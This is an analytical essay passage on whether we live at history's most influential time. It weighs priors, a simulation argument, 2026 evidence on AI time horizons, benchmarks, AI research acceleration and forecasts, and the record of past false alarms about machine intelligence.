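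This exchange shows a difficulty with using earliness to support a *present* hinge. The reasons for expecting influence to come early also apply to people who lived before us, often more strongly. One commenter on the 2019 post began with a 20% chance that the most influential moment was in the past and a 1% chance that it would come in the next ten centuries. After considering that causes come before their effects, the commenter raised the first figure to more than 50% but the second only to 2%. Spread evenly over ten centuries, 2% gives our century a 1 in 500 chance. Mogensen notes, however, that a past hinge matters little for the choice between spending and investing.

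MacAskill had no stable view of how large the update should be. He thought Ord's prior gave early people too much weight, and he preferred to compare us with all conscious beings instead of only humans, which makes us less early because so many animals lived before us. Lukas suggested mixing several priors, with perhaps 30% of the weight on an even spread, 40% on curves that decline over time and 30% on other shapes. Such a mixture does not make it astronomically unlikely that early people are the most influential, as long as any prior with a reasonable share of the weight makes it likely. MacAskill strongly agreed, so his remaining disagreement with Shlegeris and Shulman is much smaller than a prior of one in a million trillion suggests.

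### The simulation reading

We might also seem to live at a pivotal time because we are in a simulation. Future people may run detailed simulations of history that contain conscious people. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* suggests that they would be especially interested in the most influential periods, just as historians today study the industrial revolution much more than fourth-century Indonesia. Most people who seem to live in such a period might then be simulated. MacAskill is reluctant to put much weight on this, and would sooner conclude that some of the ordinary arguments for thinking the present is so influential are weak.

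A commenter on the post turned the idea into a Bayesian model with three possible reasons why we might seem to live at the hinge: we really do (with a prior of 0.1%), we live in a simulation (10%), or we have met convincing but mistaken arguments (1%). The commenter assumed that each of these would certainly make us seem to live at the hinge. The priors add up to 11.1%, so this evidence raises each probability about ninefold, to 0.9% for a real hinge, 90% for a simulation and 9% for mistaken arguments.

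The result depends heavily on the assumption that every simulation would look like the hinge. If only one simulation in a hundred did, simulations would contribute 0.1% to the total instead of 10%. A real hinge and a simulation would then each have a probability of about 8%, and mistaken arguments would account for the remaining 83%. The 10% prior is also open to dispute. Another commenter, a software engineer, thought the true figure was extraordinarily low.

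Shulman had a different answer, which holds even if simulations are very common. Suppose people at the real hinge can influence 10^60 future lives, and their descendants simulate them 10^50 times, but each simulated person can affect only their own life. If everyone who seems to live at the hinge makes the same choice, its effect on the real future is still far larger than its total effect inside the simulations, so everyone in that position should act as though they were real. Shulman accepted that the conclusion would change if most of the value in history lay inside simulations.

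The argument depends on judging the choice as a policy for everyone in the same position. In Shulman's example, people at a less influential time can affect 10^55 lives, and their descendants simulate them only 10^42 times. If each person counts only the expected effect of their own act, someone who seems to be at the hinge has a 1 in 10^50 chance of affecting 10^60 lives, or 10^10 lives in expectation. The same calculation for someone at the less influential time gives 10^13, a thousand times more. As policies, though, the choice at the hinge affects 10^60 lives, while the choice at the less influential time affects only 10^55. Shulman's answer is about what we should do, and it doesn't make it more probable that we live at a real hinge.

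### Counting the date only once

From here on, we take it as known that we live in the early twenty-first century, so every prior and likelihood ratio must be conditional on that date. Ord's prior already uses the number of people who have lived so far, so it should not be raised again because we are early. MacAskill's range of 0.1% to 1% also includes the update for our date. His prior of one in a million trillion does not, so multiplying it by a likelihood ratio that assumes the date would omit the largest update. Fast economic growth and life on a single planet are partly signs of the same early date, so we should avoid counting that part twice.

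Progress in AI can still be evidence once we know the date, because the date alone doesn't tell us when transformative AI will arrive. Suppose, for illustration, that it is equally likely to arrive in each of ten centuries, starting with ours, and that there is a 20% chance that the hinge falls in the century when it arrives. Suppose also that our century can be the hinge only if transformative AI arrives in it. Before we look at any AI research, the chance that the hinge is now is a tenth of 20%, or 2%. If we then learn that transformative AI will arrive this century, the chance rises to 20%, which takes a likelihood ratio of about 12. If we instead started by treating ourselves as a random pick among 10^100 people, we would need a ratio of about 2.5 × 10^89 to reach 20%, and almost all of that would come from knowing the date.

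## What is the evidence that transformative AI is near?

The last example supposed that we learn for certain that transformative AI will arrive this century, which nobody can know yet. No test measures whether AI is about to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, so researchers measure related things, mainly how hard a task AI can complete and how much it speeds up AI research. Forecasters then use those measurements, along with a good deal of judgement, to estimate when transformative AI will arrive.

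### How long a task can AI complete?

The most widely watched measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve, which can be written like this:

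P(model succeeds) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, b is how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the value of t at which it has an even chance of succeeding. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a human expert would need, and the model usually finishes several times faster.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, reported that the best models had a horizon of around 110 minutes and that this figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July, Wiblin puts the doubling time since mid-2024 at four months, or an eightfold increase each year.

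Forecasters have struggled to keep up. In January 2026, when the leading model had a time horizon of about five hours, Cotra, a researcher now at METR, guessed that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged that guess much too low, because METR had already estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had too few tasks that the model failed, and METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones.

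Models have come close to perfect scores on other hard tests too. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. By September 2026 an OpenAI model scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch also combines about 40 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By Wiblin's reading, this index has risen two to three times faster since September 2024 than before.

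AI solutions to open mathematical problems are evidence that doesn't depend on benchmarks. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a widely believed conjecture about how often points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Wiblin was impressed but remarked in July that the renaissance in AI mathematics he had once expected hadn't arrived. It arrived in the autumn, when OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in October. This 1991 problem concerns how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI (2026) describes the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

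A computer can check whether a program runs or a formal proof is valid. AI companies can therefore let a model make a huge number of attempts at software and mathematics problems and strengthen whatever led to the successful ones, a technique called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. We should expect fast progress in these fields whether or not similar progress is about to occur in the rest of human work, which limits how far we can generalise from them.

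### How well does the trend hold up?

Outside analysts have checked the time-horizon trend and found the growth rate more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-ran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the completion times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One possible bias is still untested. If METR hired stronger people for its harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than the measured trend.

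Another problem is that multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as human time goes from two minutes to 30. Outside that range, it rises roughly with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models had already passed the 30-minute mark by 2025, so this flat range cannot explain the rapid growth in their time horizons since then.

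The most damaging critique compares the benchmark with real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from the Epoch index, requiring 80% success instead of 50%, with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how AI performs on tasks inside those companies. For the same models, the estimated horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest models available on 1 September 2026, Naam's reconstruction gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate for its own work is about 12 minutes.

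If the gap stayed constant, it would matter less than its size suggests. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, real work would trail the benchmark by about 20 months. Naam's more important finding is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. But four months is a short record, and critics have replied that Anthropic, which has published less, may be far ahead of both companies. They have also objected that some tasks may be impossible. If nobody could do a quarter of the jobs people give a model, even a perfect model would never reach an 80% success rate.

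### How much does AI speed up AI research?

If AI does the work of improving AI, each advance could speed up the next, and progress would then be faster than past trends suggest. The best evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and looked at internal data, including scores for unreleased models.

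Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. By the published measurement, which uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. It reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

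Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR writes that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks, and the stated reason was that this material could help competitors. For outsiders, the 80% figure is therefore expert testimony, which is weaker evidence the more likely METR would be to reach the same judgement if AI were contributing much less. METR took no payment for the work, but it says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so its reading of the evidence is uncertain.

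The scores of released models alone would fit a one-time jump with no acceleration in research. Anthropic's Mythos was much larger than its predecessors, and a larger model produces a jump in scores even if research is no faster. In July Wiblin thought that progress had returned to its old rate after the jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of unreleased models, which METR has since published, rule this out. But it remains possible that there was both a jump and an acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before fits quite well.

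Even a modest speed-up of overall progress could require AI to make researchers far more productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in steps. Capabilities grow through more training compute and through better algorithms. If each normally supplies half the growth and compute keeps its old pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double. If algorithms supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Better algorithms in turn require both labour and computing power for experiments. On the simple assumption that the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each:

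discovery rate ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With compute fixed, tripling the rate of progress takes nine times the labour. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra considers a speed-up of two to three times, which takes four to nine times the labour. She then raises the estimate to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a figure of about twelve. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

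The same equation also gives a reason to expect less. If labour becomes nearly free while the supply of chips stays fixed, experiments will limit discovery, and under a less optimistic formula than Cotra's, extra labour would soon add almost nothing. Wiblin thinks automating all of Anthropic's staff might only double the pace of progress, or might raise it ten- or twentyfold. He mentions a researcher who can now do in an afternoon what took a year during a PhD a decade ago, but gains like that have only kept the field moving at a steady pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

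Anthropic's own account has moved in the same direction. In its August risk report, it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Cotra reports that in early November, Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires observed or expected progress at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. In an amended filing dated 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. This claim is partly another forecast, because Anthropic based it on what it expects from future models and its overall rate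 of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

### Where AI still falls short

Most jobs involve work that can't be checked automatically. A manager, for example, has to decide what to work on, deal with odd problems and wait months to find out whether a decision was right. Wiblin calls this kind of work messy and considers AI's poor performance at it the strongest reason to think AGI is further off.

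Tests of AI on messy work are small and unusual, but they mostly agree that current models fall short. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI by letting it run real businesses, put a model in charge of a café in Stockholm. The model hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs for a café with no way to cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000, though this alone is weak evidence because most new cafés fail under human managers too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November update, researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tried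 six leading models on tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

Models perform inconsistently even on easy problems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) gave models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, including on slightly altered versions of a question. On METR's tasks near a model's 50% horizon, the model always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third and sometimes succeeds at the rest. Repeated attempts can solve the last group, but a company that wanted to replace its staff would still need people for the tasks that the model never completes.

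These shortcomings may help explain why the economic effects look modest. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, so writing code was evidently not the only thing holding releases back. Spending on AI, however, is growing rapidly. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This growth is good evidence that AI is useful, but weaker evidence that it will soon do everything.

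How soon transformative AI arrives depends on whether AI is improving at messy work as fast as at checkable work, such as coding and mathematics. If skill in checkable work spreads to other work, continued training may be enough. If it doesn't, AI could become superhuman at coding and mathematics and still be unable to run a café. We would expect saturated benchmarks and a steep time-horizon curve up to now in either case, so these results are weak evidence for which is happening. Wiblin knows of no evaluation that measures whether the gap is closing, because nobody has found a common scale for the two kinds of work.

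### Forecasts of different milestones

Published forecasts range from next year to the middle of the century, partly because they predict different events. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Forecasters who follow AI closely more often ask when AI will take over AI research. Anthropic asked in its survey, *The AI expectations gap* (2026), whether AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

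| Who | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Experts polled by the Forecasting Research Institute, April and May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, assuming that it happens this century |
| Superforecasters in the same poll | The same | Median of 2047, on the same assumption |
| Wiblin, July 2026 | Fully automated AI research and development | "Imaginable" in 2027 and plausible in 2028, but possibly not until the mid-2030s |
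| Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, November 2026 | Claude leads Anthropic's internal research | Mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year |
| Anthropic staff, August 2026 | AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery | 91% expect it by 2030 |
| US adults, August 2026 | The same | 39% expect it by 2030 |

The institute's milestone is defined so that it comes late, because AI must beat strong professionals in *every* such occupation, including the one where this takes longest. A Nobel-level discovery requires success in only one field. Someone could consistently expect automated AI research in 2028 and the institute's milestone in 2045, although anyone who thinks automated research would quickly solve everything else will expect a much shorter gap. None of these milestones is quite the same as transformative AI. Automating AI research is closest to the usual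 example of it, but covers only one kind of research.

The medians also assume that the milestone will arrive this century. A forecaster who saw a 20% chance that it won't, and whose median if it does was 2050, would give it only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. The panel also answered before the autumn's proofs and before METR's report on Anthropic. Mowshowitz says the report led many people to expect AI sooner.

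Anthropic's staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they disagree mostly about how far it will go from here. The staff know things that outsiders don't, but they also chose to work at a company whose founders expected powerful AI, and many would profit from it. How much weight the 91% deserves also depends on how accurate such expectations have been in the past.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher working on AI governance in the US government, wrote in March that timelines of one to four years are "consistent with existing trends", and that there are no longer strong quantitative signs against an early arrival. But timelines of fifteen years might also be consistent with those trends, and if the trends fit both equally well, they don't favor either one.

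### How much of this is the same observation?

Several of the forecasts cited as evidence rely on the same data. Naam notes that the *AI 2027* scenario, a widely read forecast of superintelligence within a few years, and later forecasts by the same team often rest on METR's time-horizon data. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post, projects from the same series, using a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Cotra's January guess followed the same trend with a small upward adjustment. An early date from one of these forecasts therefore adds little evidence beyond the trend itself.

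Suppose the steep curve is four times as likely if transformative AI is near as it is if transformative AI is far off. A forecaster who only extends the curve would predict an early date in either case. Once the curve is known, the forecast therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the combined ratio stays at 4. Counting the forecast as independent evidence of the same strength would raise it to 16. A forecaster with other knowledge can add evidence only to the extent that this knowledge changes the forecast.

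The measurements also overlap. METR's main published figure for Anthropic comes from a benchmark index, so it partly reflects the same gains as the time horizons and FrontierMath. All of these, along with the mathematical proofs, depend heavily on tasks with checkable answers. If what models learn from these tasks doesn't carry over to messy work, all of these results will be misleading in the same way. METR's interviews and internal research data are more independent, but much of that evidence is redacted. The cafés, office tasks and company profits are more independent still, and they give the least support for an early arrival of transformative AI.

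### Which of MacAskill's complaints still hold?

MacAskill compared the case for a present hinge to a single clinical trial, and complained that the arguments did not rest on data, rarely extrapolated trends and had received little outside scrutiny. All three complaints are now out of date for AI capability. Researchers have several years of measurements, the growth rate still holds after reanalysis, and critics with no stake in the conclusion have examined the data task by task. The speed-up at Anthropic is also an observation about the present, though an uncertain one.

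His complaint about mechanisms is still partly right. METR can show that the time horizon has doubled at a steady rate, but nobody has a well-tested theory of why it should or when the doubling will stop. Wiblin expects the growth of training compute to slow around 2030, because AI companies will by then be buying such a large share of the world's chips that they can no longer grow by diverting chips from other uses. Extrapolating from checkable tasks to whole occupations also still depends largely on judgement.

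For the later links in the argument, the complaints hold almost in full, because nobody has a trend line for lock-in or for leverage.

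## How often has machine intelligence wrongly seemed near?

AI researchers have in the past expected human-level machines within a few decades and been wrong. How much today's signs should persuade us that transformative AI is near depends partly on how often this has happened and what evidence the earlier researchers had.

### The optimism of 1956 to 1973

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, made the most famous predictions. In a 1957 lecture, published in *Operations Research* early the next year, they predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics would take seriously, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. They also predicted that in "a visible future" machines would handle every kind of problem to which people had applied their minds. IBM's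 Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the lecture.

The extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) show that the evidence behind these predictions was thin. One program could tell a letter O from a letter A. Another, which Simon and Newell had written with a colleague, proved mathematical theorems. Computers also played decent checkers, designed small electric motors and composed counterpoint. Simon warned the audience that successful examples were "still very few".

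In the lecture, Simon and Newell distinguished well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by known methods, from ill-structured ones, such as drafting a sick-leave policy or judging how good a school system is. They conceded that executives mostly face the second kind and that computers had so far helped mainly with the first. But in 1957 these two, who were among the ablest people in the field, thought that the new programs had shown how machines could learn to do both. Forecasters today disagree about much the same gap, between work that a computer can check and messy work that it can't.

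*What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) examines what people had actually predicted about AI. Luke Muehlhauser did the work for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know whether to discount current forecasts. He read or skimmed several histories of AI and tracked down many of the original statements. Some of the early optimism was as strong as its reputation. In 1959, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 13 to 30 years. Good expected people to use that machine to design a better one, which would set off an explosion of progress. In 1962 he guessed that all this would happen in 1978. By 1970 his guess was 1994, give or take ten years, so the date had moved from 16 years away to 24.

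Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, said in 1961, when he was 33, that machines might surpass humans in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016. In 1967 he was more definite, writing that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Some press coverage went further. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was developing the perceptron, a simple neural network, with money from the US Navy. The *New York Times* reported that July that the Navy expected it to lead to a computer that could walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its own existence.

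Other famous quotations are weaker evidence that experts thought human-level AI was near. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". But in the same passage he expected people to keep their advantage in some manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services, so Muehlhauser doubts that he had human-level AI in mind. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied having said it. The article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

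Not everyone in the field shared the optimism. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer from any that existed. The best evidence of ordinary opinion is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Even then, near the end of the most optimistic period, only 27% expected computers with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, while 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years and 42% later still.

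### Lighthill and the expert systems

In 1969, a book by Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks could not do certain things, and funding for research on them soon fell to almost nothing. In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, for an independent opinion of AI research. His *Lighthill Report* (1973), based on two months of reading and talking to researchers, divided AI into practical automation, computer models of the brain, and a "bridge" between them, which was mostly building robots. Lighthill found respectable progress in the first two, though often less than researchers had hoped for, and thought the bridge was even more disappointing.

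One reason was the combinatorial explosion. As a problem gets bigger, the number of possibilities a general-purpose program has to search grows so fast that a method that works on a toy example becomes far too slow on a real one. British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. Lighthill's forecast was also wrong, but because it was too pessimistic. According to the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report*, he expected researchers to abandon the bridge work within 25 years, and they never did.

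Funding for AI returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. One, which configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain responded with their own programmes. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

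Muehlhauser thinks the expert systems boom of the 1980s was mainly excitement about useful, narrow products, rather than a second false alarm about human-level AI. The collection of forecasts he consulted has only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power towards that of the brain, and had little to do with expert systems. Researchers coined the term "AI winter" at a panel discussion in 1984, near the height of the boom, because they feared inflated expectations would end in disaster. Two years earlier, in an article Muehlhauser quotes, *Fortune* had warned of the "first-step fallacy", the mistake of thinking that a simple program that works must be on the way to real intelligence.

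### What the reviews found

Muehlhauser counts one real peak of hype about human-level AI, from 1956 to 1973, and thinks people commonly exaggerate how extreme it was. He also asked whether a careful person could have recognized at the time that the hype was unfounded. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of the AI methods of the day, which Muehlhauser judges largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers hardly replied to it. Muehlhauser guesses that he would have found Dreyfus persuasive, but says he can't know, because he read the critique already knowing how the next fifty years went.

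*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts contradicted one another considerably, and the paper reports that their predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed. If people are equally likely to say "about 20 years" whether or not AI is coming, that answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence either way.

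Part of that result was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the finding that experts and non-experts predict alike to a badly built spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. In a corrected version of the data, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the six predictions from before 1980 probably gave shorter waits, as a group, than later ones. Researchers who work on general AI expect it sooner than other AI researchers do, and people who volunteer a prediction in public give earlier dates than similar people who answer a survey. The data don't support the popular suspicion that people like to place the arrival of AI just within their own lifetimes. If they did, younger forecasters would name more distant dates, but age has almost no correlation with the predicted wait.

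The collection is also narrower than its size suggests. Muehlhauser counted 65 forecasts and found that 46 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and the people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The list is therefore evidence mostly of past optimism among people who liked to talk about the subject. Muehlhauser later reviewed long-range forecasting in general in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) and found it hard to learn much from old forecasts, partly because they were often too vague to score.

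### Recent forecasts have more often been too slow

Forecasters now answer precise questions with dates attached, so we can check their answers within a few years. In 2022 a tournament collected predictions from 169 people, some of them specialists and others superforecasters, who have excellent records on other kinds of questions. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3% and specialists 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. The same people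 expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain these results.

People who follow AI closely made more accurate forecasts over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts of 421 people with what had happened by the end of 2025. Most of the forecasters were junior, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030.

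| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real faults in software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Professional cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
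| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These enthusiasts overestimated how much the public would worry and underestimated revenue by nearly half. Their accuracy on benchmarks is little help in predicting when human-level AI will come, because those who expected it before 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. Someone can predict every benchmark result and still misjudge what the results mean for the rest of the economy.

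In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Both groups' median forecasts were about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes, already close to the year-end forecasts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the great majority of the same panel's forecasts the year before implied much slower progress than the heads of AI companies expected when they warned that superintelligence was close.

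Cotra's record for 2026 is more mixed. She gave up her time-horizon forecast within weeks. In January she had also named ten tasks, giving AI an 80% chance of doing each of five by the end of the year and a 20% chance for each of the other five. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she scored these predictions as of 13 August and judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Several AI systems had a perfect score at the 2026 Olympiad, and one had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours. But she found no clear case of AI organising a child's birthday party for 20 guests, which she had thought 80% likely, and AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100. She notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI.

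Recent forecasters have also been too optimistic, most visibly about the physical world. Levermore (2023) checked the forecasts in a 2016 survey of AI experts and found that AI had advanced faster than the experts expected in writing text and code, but more slowly in playing games and in robotics.

The most scrutinised optimistic forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then all AI research during 2027. AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, also grades it. In February 2026, its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, or 75% if each prediction counts equally instead of each category. AI's score on fixing software faults was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a predicted 85%, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly above the prediction. In the summer, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*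 (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. It also lists as clear misses the predictions that, by mid-2026, China would have merged its AI projects into one national effort and the leading American company would be secure against criminal hackers.

A scenario whose events unfold at three-quarters of the predicted speed is late but not necessarily false. But nobody can yet check its important claim, that automated coding leads within a year to superintelligence. The authors' dates have also moved in both directions, whereas Good's only moved later. Theirs moved later during 2025, and then, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the lead author's median for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028 in about three months.

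### From the record to a false alarm rate

To get a likelihood ratio from this history, we have to count something. Take the seven decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, and suppose that transformative AI was not near in any of them. If an alarm of some kind occurred in s of n such decades, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of one in another decade of the same sort:

false alarm rate = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

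The rule follows from treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely before looking at the record. In effect, it adds two imaginary decades to the record, one with an alarm and one without.

If an alarm is a confident prediction by leading experts that human-level AI is coming soon, we might count false alarms in two of the seven decades, the 1950s and the 1960s. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of alarms and two to the number of decades, then gives a false-alarm rate of 3/9, or one in three. Even if experts were certain to make such predictions when transformative AI really is near, the likelihood ratio could be no more than 3. If an alarm is instead measured performance near professional level across many kinds of intellectual work, none of the seven decades had one, so the rate is 1/9 and the ratio is at most 9. Someone who starts with a 20% probability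 that transformative AI is near would move to 43% with a ratio of 3, or 69% with a ratio of 9.

Other ways of counting are easy to defend. The first two rows below illustrate how far the count can move.

| What counts as an alarm | Decades with one | False alarm rate | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some expert expects human-level AI within 25 years | 7 | 8/9 | 1.1 |
| Professional-level performance at some intellectual task | 3 | 4/9 | 2.3 |
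| Confident predictions by leading experts | 2 | 3/9 | 3 |
| Professional-level performance across many kinds of intellectual work | 0 | 1/9 | 9 |

The second row counts the expert systems of the 1980s, Deep Blue in the 1990s and AI's victories over champion Go players in the 2010s. Some early researchers believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding human thought, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov and could do nothing else. So the low false alarm rate in the last row depends on the word "many". A sceptic who thinks that coding and mathematics will prove as narrow as chess did would use the second row instead.

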